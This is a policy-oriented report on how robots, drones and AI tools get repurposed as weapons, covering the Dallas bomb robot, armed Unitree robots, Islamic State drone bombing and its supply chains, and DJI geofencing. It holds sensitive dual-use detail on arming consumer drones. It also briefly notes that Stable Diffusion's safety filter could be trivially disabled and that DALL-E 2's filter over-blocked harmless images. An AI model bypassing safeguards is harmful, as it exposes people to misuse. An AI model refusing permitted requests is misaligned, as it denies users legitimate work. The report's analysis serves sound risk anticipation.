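# How users turn harmless robots, drones, software and AI agents into weapons, and what deployers can anticipate

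## What it takes to turn a harmless product into a weapon, and what counts as anticipating it

Repurposing means using a product for something its maker did not design it to do. It matters for safety when the new use is to injure, attack, steal from or stalk someone. A bomb-disposal robot is designed to approach a suspicious package so that no officer has to, but it can also carry a bomb to a person, which Dallas police used one to do in 2016. Which such uses should the robot's supplier expect, and which can it prevent while keeping the robot suitable for bomb disposal?

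The developer and the deployer share that problem. The developer builds the product or, in the case of AI, trains the model. The deployer supplies it to others or runs it as a service, and can set the terms of use. One company may be both. The problem is now pressing for companies that deploy AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner.

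Misuse here means use by a person who intends harm or breaks the terms of use. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, limit the word to intentional use of AI to cause harm, which leaves out accidents and incompetence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines "malicious use" in much the same way. A deployer needs a slightly wider definition because its terms of use may forbid conduct that nobody means as harm, such as flying a drone where the maker has told customers not to. Misuse does not include harm that an AI agent causes without anyone intending it. An agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake has malfunctioned, which calls for different remedies.

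### The parts of a repurposing

Harmful repurposing involves a person with a motive, a product that does some but not all of what that person needs, and a shortage or obstacle that makes improvising worth the trouble.

The products that users turn into weapons usually do ordinary things. They carry things, reach places, see, hide or automate work. In *User Innovation in Military Drone Development*, a study of the war in Ukraine based mainly on press coverage, Berthelsen and Hartmann (2026) call the decisive step "affordance discovery", meaning that a user notices what else an existing product could do. Soldiers who had flown drones to photograph weddings saw that the same drones could watch enemy positions. Others saw that a racing drone was fast and agile enough to serve as a small guided missile, and that a drone strong enough to spray crops could lift a bomb.

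An add-on is the part, program or skill that a user must supply before a harmless product can do harm. A camera drone needs no add-on to spy on people but does need one to bomb them. Argentino, Maher and Winter (2021), in *Violent Extremist Innovation*, compared jihadist groups with racially and ethnically motivated extremists. The latter had used drones to film their own rallies and, in a few cases, to scout targets, including mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. As of 2021 they had not armed one, possibly, the researchers suggest, because a suitable payload is hard to get in Western countries. Driving a car into a crowd takes no add-on. The researchers list an attack on protesters in Charlottesville in August 2017 and about 104 rammings between May and September 2020, mostly at Black Lives Matter protests. This pattern is what one would expect if supplying the add-on were the hard part,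 but the comparison is loose, since a car attack also takes less planning and many of those drivers may have belonged to no movement.

If it is, the add-on may also be the best place to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell point out that much of the export control around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their precursors, not knowledge of their toxicity. Someone who gets a new toxin from a model still needs the ingredients and a way to make it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, makes the broader point that serious harm often takes a chain of tasks, that a model helps with only some of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may affect the risk more than the model does.

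That is less reassuring when the missing add-on is a skill, because an AI model can sometimes supply it. Uplift is how much more harm a person can do with a tool than without it, or how much faster they can do it. Researchers estimate it with an uplift study, which compares how well some people do a task with the AI model and how well others do it with a baseline such as ordinary internet access. The U.S. AI Safety Institute describes several limits of such tests. Evaluators may be unable to imitate a real attacker's time, money and niche expertise, a realistic trial may be too dangerous or unethical to run, and success on one task may not predict success on another that looks similar. A high score on a dangerous task also doesn't prove uplift if attackers already have tools that serve them better.

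A maker mostly cannot see what a user intends or lacks. *Miniature Menace*, a study of drone use by violent non-state groups, attributes the appeal of shop-bought drones to these groups' lack of the billions of dollars, advanced technology and years of work that military drones take. Lacking a weapon is not enough to make a group invent one, however. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a model of terrorist innovation by Dass, lists technical capacity, leadership and outside support among the things that drive innovation, and notes that more money lets a group invest in research. Improvising is probably most attractive to people with enough skill and money to alter a product but not enough money to buy the proper weapon. A rich organisation can face a different obstacle, as when a police force has plenty of guns but no safe way to bring one near an armed man.

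### Why the useful function is hard to remove

A robot arm that can place an explosive charge beside a suspicious package can place one beside anything else. Software that finds security holes helps both the engineers who patch them and the criminals who exploit them. In cases like these, the maker cannot remove the harmful function and keep the useful one, because they are the same function. Any restriction has to depend instead on who the user is, where the product operates, what the user attaches to it, or what the user appears to be doing.

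Each of those is an imperfect indicator of intent, so restrictions also affect honest users. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, which is unfavourable when a measure reduces legitimate use more than it reduces misuse. Their example from early 2023 is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which would not generate a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. They still think a restriction is justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. The DALL-E 2 filter does poorly on at least the last condition because it blocked harmless pictures.

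Misuse is harder to anticipate when a product is general-purpose. The supplier of a crop sprayer can list what it does, but a general-purpose model can end up in products and lines of work that its developer never considered. The U.S. AI Safety Institute puts this difficulty first on its list of obstacles to managing misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such settings "open-ended domains", where developers typically cannot foresee and test every possible use. An AI agent with a browser and a code runner works in one of these domains.

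### Inventive users, well-meaning and otherwise

Many people who mean no harm alter the products they use. In *Democratizing Innovation*, the MIT scholar Eric von Hippel (2005) gathered studies in which between 10 and nearly 40 percent of users had developed or modified a product. About half of those studies were not designed to give representative rates, and later surveys cited by Berthelsen and Hartmann put the share among ordinary consumers at six percent at most, though six percent of a million customers is still 60,000 people. Users know their own needs and circumstances, makers know their technology, and both kinds of knowledge are hard to pass on. As a result, users tend to invent new functions, while makers tend to improve functions they already understand. Users tend to build their prototypes cheaply by modifying existing products, and then give their ideas away. When a windsurfer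 in Hawaii added footstraps to a board to control jumps, about ten others were sailing with various kinds of footstraps within a day or two. Makers are therefore badly placed to foresee new functions, which matter most here, and von Hippel adds that it is very hard to identify the valuable inventors before they have invented anything. He advises manufacturers to seek out "lead users", people whose needs are ahead of the market and who would gain most from a solution. At 3M, managers forecast annual sales of $146 million for the average product idea found this way, compared with $18 million for ideas from the usual process.

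It is unclear how much of this applies to people who want to hurt someone. The war in Ukraine suggests that much of it does. Berthelsen and Hartmann find that frontline soldiers are a significant source of new drone designs and methods, and they discuss the idea that a crisis turns more users into lead users by sharpening their needs. The analogy is weaker when it comes to sharing. Users reveal their inventions freely when they have little to lose by it, and earlier research on military units found soldiers hiding theirs from the bureaucracy. Burglars and stalkers have much stronger reasons to keep quiet. A deployer that watches its most inventive customers to learn about misuse will therefore hear about some of it late, although armed groups that film their attacks for propaganda are an exception.

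Psychologists have studied harmful intent directly. Cropley and Cropley, in *Creativity and Crime*, define creativity as making something new that serves its maker's own goals, so fraud can be creative too. Creativity is malevolent when the maker intends to harm others. *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity* (Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas, 2025) distinguishes this from "negative" creativity, which hurts people through carelessness. One laboratory test resembles repurposing. It asks people for original uses of an everyday object such as a brick, and some researchers count how many of the answers are weapons. Few are when nothing in the task provokes people. In other experiments, people threatened with heavy losses in a game thought up more malevolent tactics in a later negotiation, and people shut out of a group devised more malevolent revenge,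 even against strangers who had nothing to do with it. Terrorists and psychopaths are therefore not the only people who invent ways to do harm. Having such an idea is also very different from acting on it. Test scores correlate only weakly (between 0.14 and 0.36) with people's own accounts of their harmful creativity, and those accounts may themselves be a poor guide to what people do.

Product designers who ask what else their product might do will probably think of few weapons, like people who take the brick test without being provoked. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues also argue that original ways of causing harm are likely to do more damage because nobody can reasonably anticipate them. But most attackers are not original. According to an account of Dass's model in Small Wars Journal, terrorist groups often copy tactics that have worked for others. A maker may therefore fairly be surprised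 by the first armed drone, but has little excuse for being surprised after dozens have been used.

### Four questions about anticipation

A maker can be right about one aspect of a misuse and wrong about the rest. Four specific questions are therefore more useful than asking whether the maker saw the misuse coming. They apply to every case, from the Dallas robot to the AI agent.

1. Did the maker foresee the kind of use? The maker of a crop-spraying drone may have worried about someone spraying poison and never about someone hanging a bomb from the frame.
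2. Did it foresee the users? A company that sells robots only to bomb squads may plan for theft and overlook the bomb squad.
3. Did it foresee the scale? Military analysts expected cost and technical demands to hold back the spread of drones in war, Berthelsen and Hartmann note, yet Ukrainian industry produced 1.5 million small camera-steered attack drones in 2024 alone.
4. Did its countermeasure work? Early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter that, according to Anderljung and Hazell, users could disable with trivial effort.

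Stable Diffusion shows that the answers to these questions can differ. Its developer had foreseen the kind of use, since it built a filter against it, but that foresight did little good. Current guidance covers the questions unevenly. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends a "threat profile" that describes the malicious task, who might attempt it, how they would use the model and how harm would follow. This covers the kind of use and the users, but scale requires a separate estimate of likelihood and impact, which is harder to make and easier to leave vague.

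The questions also distinguish a maker that never thought of a harmful use from one that thought of it and sold the product anyway, even though their products may do identical damage. The first needs better ways to look for possible misuse, while the second made a decision that outsiders can ask it to justify. It may have a respectable reason, such as that the product adds little to what attackers can already do, or that the only available restriction would severely limit the product for everyone else. Fear of losing sales is a weaker reason. To tell the two makers apart, an investigator has to look at what the company wrote down before the harm occurred, including risk assessments, design changes and terms of use. A clause that forbids customers to mount weapons on a robot is good evidence that somebody foresaw armed robots, but it is not evidence that anybody enforced the clause. Ignorance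 is not always a defence, since the law may also hold a maker responsible for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is misuse it should have expected from ordinary knowledge of how people behave.

The answers to the four questions don't determine whether a use was wrong. The jihadist group Islamic State modified commercial drones to drop munitions from 2016, and Ukrainian soldiers did the same to defend their country after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Police in Dallas used a robot to deliver a bomb, which would have been a crime if a private citizen had done it out of spite. Techniques also spread between these groups, and the Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* predicts that drone methods from the war in Ukraine will lead to a new burst of terrorist drone attacks. Anderljung and Hazell acknowledge that misuse is a contentious and political concept, so they limit themselves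 to cases that most people would condemn. A deployer can't do that, because its terms of use have to address police officers and soldiers. It can ban the modification for everyone, including police and soldiers, or it can make exceptions, which requires finding out who its customers are.

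## Robots used to carry explosives and guns

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot dead five police officers at a protest in Dallas and then retreated to the second floor of a community college. According to CNN's *How robot, explosives took out Dallas sniper in unprecedented way* (2016), police fought a 45-minute gun battle with him and negotiated for two hours. The police chief, David Brown, told his SWAT team to find a creative plan that would keep more officers out of the line of fire. They put a pound of the explosive C-4 on the arm of their bomb-disposal robot, drove it up to a wall with Johnson on the other side, and set off the charge, killing him. "They improvised this whole idea in about 15, 20 minutes," Brown said. The robot, which the department had bought in 2008 for about $151,000, had minor damage to its arm but still worked.

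The plan took little time because the police already had the explosives and a robot whose normal job included placing them. The military-robotics writer Singer (2016) explained in *First robot to kill a civilian?* that SWAT teams keep small explosive charges for blowing open locked doors, and bomb squads set off charges beside suspected bombs to destroy them. A weight limit would not have helped, because the robot's arm could lift 60 pounds at full stretch and the charge weighed one pound.

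According to AlterNet (2016), Brown identified the robot as a Remotec Andros Mark V-A1, correcting a police statement from a few days earlier that had named the Remotec F-5. Remotec is a subsidiary of the arms company Northrop Grumman. Brown's account is the most credible, since he gave a year and a price that fit a 2008 city document, found by Fortune (2016), in which Dallas police sought a robot for up to $207,671. The Congressional Research Service analyst James (2016), in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, also gives the Mark V-A1. Some early reports had suggested a MARCbot, a small scouting robot that US soldiers had once armed in Iraq.

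The president of RoboteX, which sells robots to other Texas police departments, and a spokesman for Pedsco, a Canadian maker of bomb-disposal robots, told The Intercept that they had never heard of police using any company's robot to kill. The Pedsco spokesman was less surprised, however. He said that the robots often have mounts for water cannons and shotguns, and that dealing remotely with an armed person "would not be that much different" from dealing with a suspicious package. He also recalled that police in Prince George's County, Maryland, used a robot's water cannon in 1993 to disarm a suspect hiding in a closet. Northrop Grumman, which also makes bomb-disposal robots, declined to comment.

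CNN found that Remotec offered accessories for the robot that included a modified 12-gauge shotgun and mounts for gas canisters and for 37mm and 40mm launchers. A 2009 presentation for Seattle's police, which The Intercept obtained, lists a semi-automatic shotgun among the accessories and weapons for that city's Andros. Remotec therefore knew that its customers might want to mount a gun on the robot, and had little reason to be astonished when one was used to carry a bomb. The accessories don't prove that the company expected police to kill anyone with the robot, because they have other uses, such as breaking open a door.

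### The MARCbot in Iraq

Soldiers had done much the same about a decade earlier, with a far cheaper machine. The MARCbot looked like a toy truck with a camera on a mast, and US troops in Iraq used it to look under cars for hidden bombs. Singer's *Robots at War* (2009) reports that one unit fitted its MARCbots with Claymore anti-personnel mines. If the soldiers suspected an insurgent was waiting in an alley, they sent a robot in first and set off the mine if they found him. Singer calls the MARCbot the first ground robot to draw blood in Iraq.

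The story is based on what a soldier told Singer, and the two versions differ. In 2009 Singer described a practice and put the robot's price at $5,000, while the 2016 commentary describes a single incident and a price of about $8,000. In both versions, people improvised on the spot, without any doctrine or training manual. William Cohen, who helped design the MARCbot at the engineering firm Exponent, told Liedtke and Fowler (2016), in *Killer robot used by Dallas police opens ethical debate*, that the robot was built to save lives. He was relieved that no more officers had died in Dallas but worried about what limits police would set in future.

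Price probably affects who improvises this way. Each attack with a MARCbot destroyed the robot, and Singer remarks that the Army had not billed the soldiers. Atherton, in *Did The Dallas Bomb Robot Set A Precedent For Police?*, argues that an Andros, at roughly $200,000 in 2016 dollars, is usually worth more for disposing of bombs than for delivering one. That is a reason to expect few repetitions with expensive robots, but the Dallas robot survived, which weakens the argument.

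By the time Singer wrote in 2009, Foster-Miller had modified its own bomb-disposal robot, the TALON, to carry a rifle, a machine gun or a grenade launcher. This was a much clearer warning to the industry than a soldier's anecdote. Makers therefore knew that a bomb-disposal robot could be a good weapon platform, but they apparently had not considered that a police customer would turn one into a weapon in 15 minutes.

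### Whether the police were right

Brown said that every other option would have exposed officers to great danger, and the mayor, Mike Rawlings, agreed with the decision. One expert whom James quotes said that when circumstances legally justify lethal force, they justify it in essentially any form. Another saw no basic ethical difference between the robot and a police sniper's rifle. CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* reported in 2018 that a grand jury had declined to charge the officers.

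Critics mostly accept that police may kill a man who is shooting at them, but they ask whether this still applies when the officers are out of his reach. A robot can give police more time, which weakens the argument that they had to kill at once. The law professor Elizabeth Joh, quoted in Stanford CIS's *DALLAS*, doubted that decisions about "objectively reasonable" force are the same when the officer is far away. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, asked in the same article why the robot could not have carried tear gas. Gas has its own dangers. In 2011 police in Tennessee strapped tear gas grenades to a robot and accidentally set fire to a mobile home. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Dallas officers considered gas and ruled it out, because the authorities refused requests for the negotiation transcripts and other records while the investigation was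 open.

The other worry is that more police forces will copy Dallas. Singer and Atherton both recall that police in Philadelphia dropped two bombs from a helicopter on the house of the radical group MOVE in 1985, starting a fire that killed 11 people and destroyed dozens of neighbouring houses. Police forces kept buying helicopters but did not make a practice of bombing from them. That is only partly reassuring, because the Philadelphia bombing was a catastrophe that nobody would want to copy. The Dallas method killed only the man it was meant for, and New York's police commissioner said he had no problem with how Dallas had used it.

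### Walking robots and the 2022 pledge

Four-legged robots brought the problem to companies whose customers went beyond bomb squads. Boston Dynamics began selling Spot, a robot the size of a large dog, for jobs such as industrial inspection. In February 2021 the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on one and let the public drive it around a gallery by remote control. Boston Dynamics objected publicly. Its terms of sale already forbade customers to use the robot to harm or intimidate people or animals, and it checked buyers against a US government list of people barred from receiving exports, according to Vice. A company executive told Digital Trends that he had refused a lucrative sale to a haunted house that wanted Spot to frighten visitors.

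A customer who broke the terms risked losing the warranty on a $74,500 robot, and Gizmodo Australia reported that Boston Dynamics could also disable a robot remotely. Losing the warranty is a weak deterrent, because someone who mounts a gun on such an expensive robot presumably doesn't care much about repairs. Remote disabling is a much stronger one, but the company has to learn of the misuse and be able to connect to the robot. MSCHF advertised its stunt in advance, but a person planning an attack would not, and might also keep the robot offline.

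Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, sold similar robots far more cheaply and had much less control over them. In August 2022, a Russian news agency filmed what looked like Unitree's Go1 model carrying a rocket launcher at an arms fair near Moscow. South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* says the company responded that its products were for civilians only, that it had not known about this use, and that it could not trace the robot because resellers had handled it. Videos of private individuals strapping guns to walking robots were also spreading online.

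Two months later Unitree, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. *Open letter pledges not to weaponize robots* (Crowe, 2022) reprinted the text. The signatories promised not to weaponise their advanced mobile robots or the software that controls them, and not to help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended uses "when possible" and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse.

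The letter does not require signatories to trace robots sold through resellers, disable an armed robot or stop supplying a customer who arms one, and it provides for no outside check. The signatories also wrote that they were "not taking issue with existing technologies" that governments use for defence and law enforcement. It is unclear whether that clause permits an army to put a rifle on a signatory's robot, since such a robot is hardly an existing military technology, but the clause makes the pledge much easier to keep. Open Robotics, one of the signatories, acknowledged in *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) that it gives its software away under such permissive licences that limiting its use in weapons is difficult, if not impossible.

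### What happened to Unitree's robots

Unitree's robots have since appeared with weapons several times. The Reuters investigation *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (Martina, 2026) and the risk-research company Kharon report the clearest cases.

| Date | Who armed the robot | Model | Weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September or November 2023 | US Marines, in a test | Go1 | Rocket launcher | Martina (September), Kharon (November) |
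| May 2024 | Chinese army, in an exercise with Cambodia | B1 | Assault rifle | Martina |
| April 2025 | Chinese army, in a propaganda video | Go2 | Automatic rifle | Kharon |
| July 2025 | A Chinese vocational college and a military training team | Two Unitree robots | A rifle on one, a rocket launcher on the other | Kharon |

Other reports need more careful reading. In early 2026 Janes identified at least five robots that looked identical to Unitree's B2 and were helping Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers clear buildings, but it did not describe them as armed. *China's newest robotic wolf climbs rocks, and carries heavy loads* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that an armed version of Unitree's new AS2-W had appeared in military drills in Mongolia. The AS2-W is easy to confuse with the "robot wolf" that Chinese television had shown with the army earlier that year, but Kharon established that a different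 firm, a subsidiary of a state-owned defence group, makes that robot.

Unitree has consistently said that it makes civilian products and does no business with the military. After the 2024 exercise, NZ Herald reported that it was not publicly known how the army had obtained its robot. Kharon's search of procurement records suggests one possible route, through universities. At least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence work. One of them, the North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology", two months after Unitree had promised to review its customers' intended uses where possible. The records do not prove that this university supplied the army, or that Unitree saw the document, but a serious review should have caught this sort of customer. Since March 2025, Chinese rules have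 restricted what anyone may publish about the military, so the company might be unable to say what it knows.

The United States has responded mainly out of worry about China. According to Martina, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, and in July the Federal Communications Commission banned imports of future models of foreign-made walking robots. US Marines had earlier armed a Unitree robot, and the Army had sought others for research.

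American police forces also buy these robots because of their low price. The Wire China found that police in Topeka, Kansas, paid $5,360 for their first, while Los Angeles's Spot cost $277,918. Topeka sends its robot in ahead of officers when, for example, a suspect has barricaded himself in a building. That is a sensible use, and nothing suggests that Topeka has considered arming the robot. But the robot is meant for situations like the one in Dallas, and it cost about as much as a MARCbot, so Atherton's argument that a robot is too valuable to blow up does not apply to it.

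### Laws and police policies

Most rules on armed police robots are still local or pending. San Francisco reversed itself in 2022 and became the first city to ban its police from using deadly force by robot, according to *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* (Guariglia, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Guariglia considers such a ban too narrow and thinks a good policy should also cover drones and less-lethal force such as pepper spray and tasers. A company called Campus Guardian Angel planned to start school trials in Georgia and Florida in autumn 2026, using drones that crash into an attacker or shoot irritants. The chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, has also said it was a mistake to suggest the company would stop the military from arming its drones. Guariglia fears that whether police drones are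 armed now depends more on companies' private ethics than on law.

A reasonable argument against a total ban is that it would have prevented Dallas police from using a robot to stop a man who had already killed five people, which they did without risking another life. A rule that allows lethal robots only as a last resort would still allow this, but officers would have to judge during a standoff whether they had reached that point. In 2016 James set out two milder options for Congress. It could attach conditions to the bomb-disposal robots that the military passes on to police (479 between 2006 and 2014), or it could require police departments to have written limits on the robots' tactical use before they receive federal grants.

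A Massachusetts bill would go further by banning people from making, selling or operating robots or drones with mounted weapons. It would also ban using robots to threaten, harass or physically restrain people, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. Police would need warrants for some uses, according to LegiPlex's *Massachusetts House Bill H1978* (2025). The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* would exempt the Defense Department, its contractors, and companies with a waiver to test ways of preventing weaponisation. The Robot Report noted that a lawyer for Boston Dynamics testified in favour. The company has a commercial interest in public trust, but a law would also bind competitors and buyers who never signed the pledge. At the end of June 2026 the Senate version was still with the Committee on Ways and Means.

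### What the makers anticipated

Judging by the accessory list, Remotec foresaw guns on its robot. Using the robot to deliver an explosive charge to a person was a small extension of that use, but no public document shows that anyone at the company had considered it before 2016. Boston Dynamics had clearly foreseen harmful use by 2021, since its contract forbade it. Unitree had seen what looked like its own robot with a rocket launcher before it signed the pledge, so it had foreseen the kind of use that followed.

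Manufacturers did worse at foreseeing who would arm their robots. In Dallas, the user was the legitimate customer and had the training and authority a careful supplier would look for, so screening for criminals would have found nothing wrong. The 2022 letter warns of "untrustworthy people" and a small number of individuals with makeshift weapons, yet the best-documented armed Unitree robots since then have belonged to the Chinese army and the US Marines. The signatories either misjudged who would arm their products or preferred to avoid conflict with governments.

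The scale of the problem is harder to assess. Police already had hundreds of suitable robots when Dallas police used one, and Unitree alone sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to Martina. Few robots are known to have been armed, and most of those appeared in tests, exercises or propaganda. Analysts Kharon consulted expect robot dogs to have limited use in battle for now. A maker that predicted a small problem would have been right so far, but the number of robots someone could arm is growing quickly.

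No report describes any countermeasures on the Dallas robot, and the pledge did not keep weapons off Unitree's products. Boston Dynamics' combination of buyer checks, contract terms and remote disabling is more convincing on paper, and the company has the advantage of selling fewer, more expensive robots to customers it can question. Unitree sells some models on Amazon and others through distributors. It told reporters in August 2022 that it could not trace a robot sold through resellers, so it had little basis for promising two months later to review what customers intended to do with its robots.

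## How the Islamic State armed consumer drones

Between 2014 and 2017, while it held large parts of Iraq and Syria, the Islamic State turned hobbyists' camera drones into small bombers. Other terrorist groups have also armed drones, but *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) singles out this programme for its scale and its effect on major battles. *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) describes in detail how the group built it.

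### From filming to bombing

A video from August 2014 first showed that the Islamic State was flying the DJI Phantom, according to the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Drones in Iraq and Syria* (2016). The Phantom, a four-rotor camera drone released in 2013, came ready to fly. Its Chinese maker, DJI, had 70 percent of the consumer drone market in 2015. The group used drones to film propaganda, scout enemy positions, correct mortar fire and guide suicide drivers through the streets of Mosul.

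The Islamic State was planning to bomb with drones by 2015. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Islamic State's Drone Documents* (2017) analyses 21 documents from a building the group had used in Mosul. Two are four-page forms that drone crews filled in after flights, with boxes for six kinds of mission, including "Bombing" and "Explosive Plane". Both crews had ticked the box for training, so the forms are evidence of planning rather than of attacks.

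The Islamic State's armed drones first killed people in October 2016, after Kurdish soldiers brought one down in Iraq and took it back to their base to inspect it. A bomb hidden inside exploded and killed two of them. This method works only until soldiers learn to leave fallen drones alone. On 24 January 2017, the Islamic State released a video with nearly a dozen scenes of drones dropping munitions on people and vehicles. The video was propaganda and left out the misses, but the US military had reported such attacks in Mosul 12 days earlier.

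The attacks then multiplied. General Raymond Thomas, who led US special operations, recalled a day in early 2017 when 70 drones flew within 24 hours, with 12 overhead at once, and the Iraqi advance nearly stopped. American aircraft controlled the sky above the drones, but troops on the ground could respond only with small arms. Rassler puts the peak in spring 2017, with 60 to more than 100 bombing attacks a month across Iraq and Syria around then. The press reports behind those numbers date from February, so the rate at the peak is uncertain. In June, a fighter near Raqqa told French journalists that drones had already bombed his side three times that morning and did so 15 or 16 times every day.

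By September the programme was collapsing. With two days left in the month, US-backed fighters had reported the group's drones only seven times, according to *Islamic State's Drone Operation Faltering, But U.S. Commanders See Broader Danger Ahead* (Hennigan, 2017). These were reports of sightings, not attacks.

The drones killed fewer people than their reputation suggests. The New York Times' *Pentagon tests technology to fight ISIS drones* (2017) reports that they killed more than a dozen Iraqi soldiers and wounded more than 50. Brown and colleagues later counted more than 100 killed or wounded and at least 56 military vehicles destroyed. Bangor Daily News' *Use of weaponized drones by ISIS spurs terrorism fears* (2017) calls the Islamic State's own casualty claims "almost certainly exaggerated". Civilians may have suffered more than soldiers. In February 2017 a surgeon in Mosul estimated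 that one hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from drone attacks. Two weeks at that rate would exceed the military toll.

### Why it worked

DJI had already solved the hard problems, such as stable flight and live video, and sold its drones for roughly $1,000 to $1,500. The Islamic State added simple, cheap parts that let a drone release a small munition. A drone-industry representative told the Combating Terrorism Center that a "sophisticated high schooler" could assemble the sort of equipment on the group's shopping lists.

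The munition is harder to get, but the Islamic State had captured military stores and factories. RANE's *Beyond the Buzz* (2017) predicted that jihadists in the West would find drones easy to buy but would struggle to find anything light and deadly enough to drop. This supports Argentino and colleagues' suggestion that the lack of a payload has kept Western extremists from arming drones.

The Islamic State built a fleet of modified drones by organising the work centrally. Its Committee of Military Manufacturing and Development oversaw the drone units. Units in different provinces used the same report form, which had equipment checklists and a space to record whether the mission had succeeded. In October 2015 a provincial governor asked the committee to give the local aviation brigade whatever it needed. Investigators had found that the group's rocket and mortar production used central specifications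 and quality inspectors, and Rassler infers that it ran drone production in much the same way. The evidence for drones is thinner because it comes from 21 papers, probably a tiny fraction of what the group wrote.

The group also needed a steady supply of drones. Rassler counts purchases from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Nine were American and Canadian companies that sold parts and equipment in 2014 and 2015 to a network run by Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi who owned technology businesses in Britain and had joined the group in Syria. Rassler, who corresponded with an FBI agent about the case, reports that this equipment was probably for a project to counter American drones. The other seven sold nine consumer drones that investigators later recovered in Iraq. Nine drones cannot account for so many attacks, so the group must have had other suppliers. *The Controller*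 (Albæk et al., 2020) describes another network, run by the Danish engineering graduate Basil Hassan, that stretched from Europe through Turkey to Syria.

Some of Sujan's orders should have looked odd. On 24 March 2015 one company received an order for $1,376 worth of drone parts and 11 repeat orders, totalling more than $16,000. All were to be shipped to Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city about an hour's drive from a border town under Islamic State control. Another company cancelled an order for ten devices that detect hidden GPS trackers because the buyer wanted them sent to an address that didn't match the PayPal account. This was presumably a routine fraud precaution, so the company didn't need to suspect terrorism to stop the order.

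### The trail of the nine drones

Conflict Armament Research, a London-based organisation that documents weapons recovered in war zones, used serial numbers to trace the nine drones to their sellers. According to Rassler, these were distributors or websites in Lebanon, Turkey, Uzbekistan, India and Kuwait. In several cases someone bought the drone in one country, activated it in a second and used it in a third. To activate a drone, a new owner logs in to the maker's app before flying it. An Indian website sold one drone in August 2016. Its owner activated it that November, apparently in the United Kingdom, and Iraqi forces found it soon afterwards in Tal Afar, in northern Iraq. The British location is uncertain because people can disguise their location online. One of two drones from a Kuwaiti site was activated in Iraq itself.

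Conflict Armament Research's *Procurement Networks Behind Islamic State Improvised Weapon Programmes* (2020) gives a fuller account. Its investigators examined 28 captured quadcopters and traced seven, this time to Kuwait, Lebanon, Singapore, Turkey and Uzbekistan, so the two samples overlap but are not identical. The Singapore distributor had sold one of the drones in August 2016 as part of a batch of 150 for a company in Dubai, which resold them one at a time, for cash, through a small electronics shop. The company kept no record of customers or serial numbers, and no rule in Dubai required it to at the time. In Lebanon, the trail ended with a distributor whose records show 21 drones going to an IT company in Baghdad, including one that Iraqi forces later captured. The Baghdad company denies buying any.

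Nobody along this route had the whole picture.

| Point in the chain | What was visible | What was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, at shipment | The distributor or importer, the quantity | Who would finally buy each drone |
| Customs | A consignment for Dubai labelled "digital cameras" | That the boxes held drones |
| Distributor | The size and frequency of a retailer's orders | The retailer's customers |
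| Shop | A person paying cash for a drone | Where the drone would go, and why |
| Manufacturer, at activation | An account and an apparent location | Whether the account holder was the real user |

Sellers of explosives ingredients had better clues than drone sellers did. A small mobile-phone dealer in Şanlıurfa, for instance, ordered six tonnes of aluminium paste, an industrial material that is made for paints and coatings but that the group used in explosives. Conflict Armament Research suggests that the group's buyers spread their drone purchases across many shops because drones were on sale everywhere and a bulk order would have needed a large, traceable bank transfer. A shopkeeper who sells one camera drone to one customer sees nothing unusual. The distributor could have noticed that a single shop was taking around 100 drones a month at the height of demand, but drones were widely popular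 at the time.

The most useful clue would have come from matching sales records with activation records. A drone sold in Dubai and activated near Mosul a few weeks later would be worth investigating, but the shop had not recorded serial numbers, and journalists and Iraqi soldiers also flew drones around Mosul. Conflict Armament Research concludes that warning signs in such supply chains are often visible only to distributors, not manufacturers, and that no single sign is proof. Since May 2017 the United Arab Emirates has required buyers to register drones, which would give investigators a name to start from.

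### DJI's no-fly zones and activation rule

DJI published its *Statement on Media Reports of IED Incident in Iraq* (2016) days after news of the two Kurdish soldiers' deaths. The company condemned the attack and pointed out that the authorities had not identified the drone's make. It offered technical help to governments that made lawful requests but announced no change to its products.

In late February 2017, DJI quietly made large parts of Iraq and Syria no-fly zones, according to VICE News' *ISIS will no longer be able to use DJI drones as weapons*. It used geofencing, software that compares a drone's GPS position with a map of areas its maker has restricted and stops or limits the drone there. When DJI was mainly concerned with places such as airports and stadiums, the app warned pilots near a restricted area and the drone would not enter, although users with verified accounts could unlock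 some locations (Fortune, 2015). The drone would not take off inside a full no-fly zone, and it slowed down and hovered at the border, according to Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

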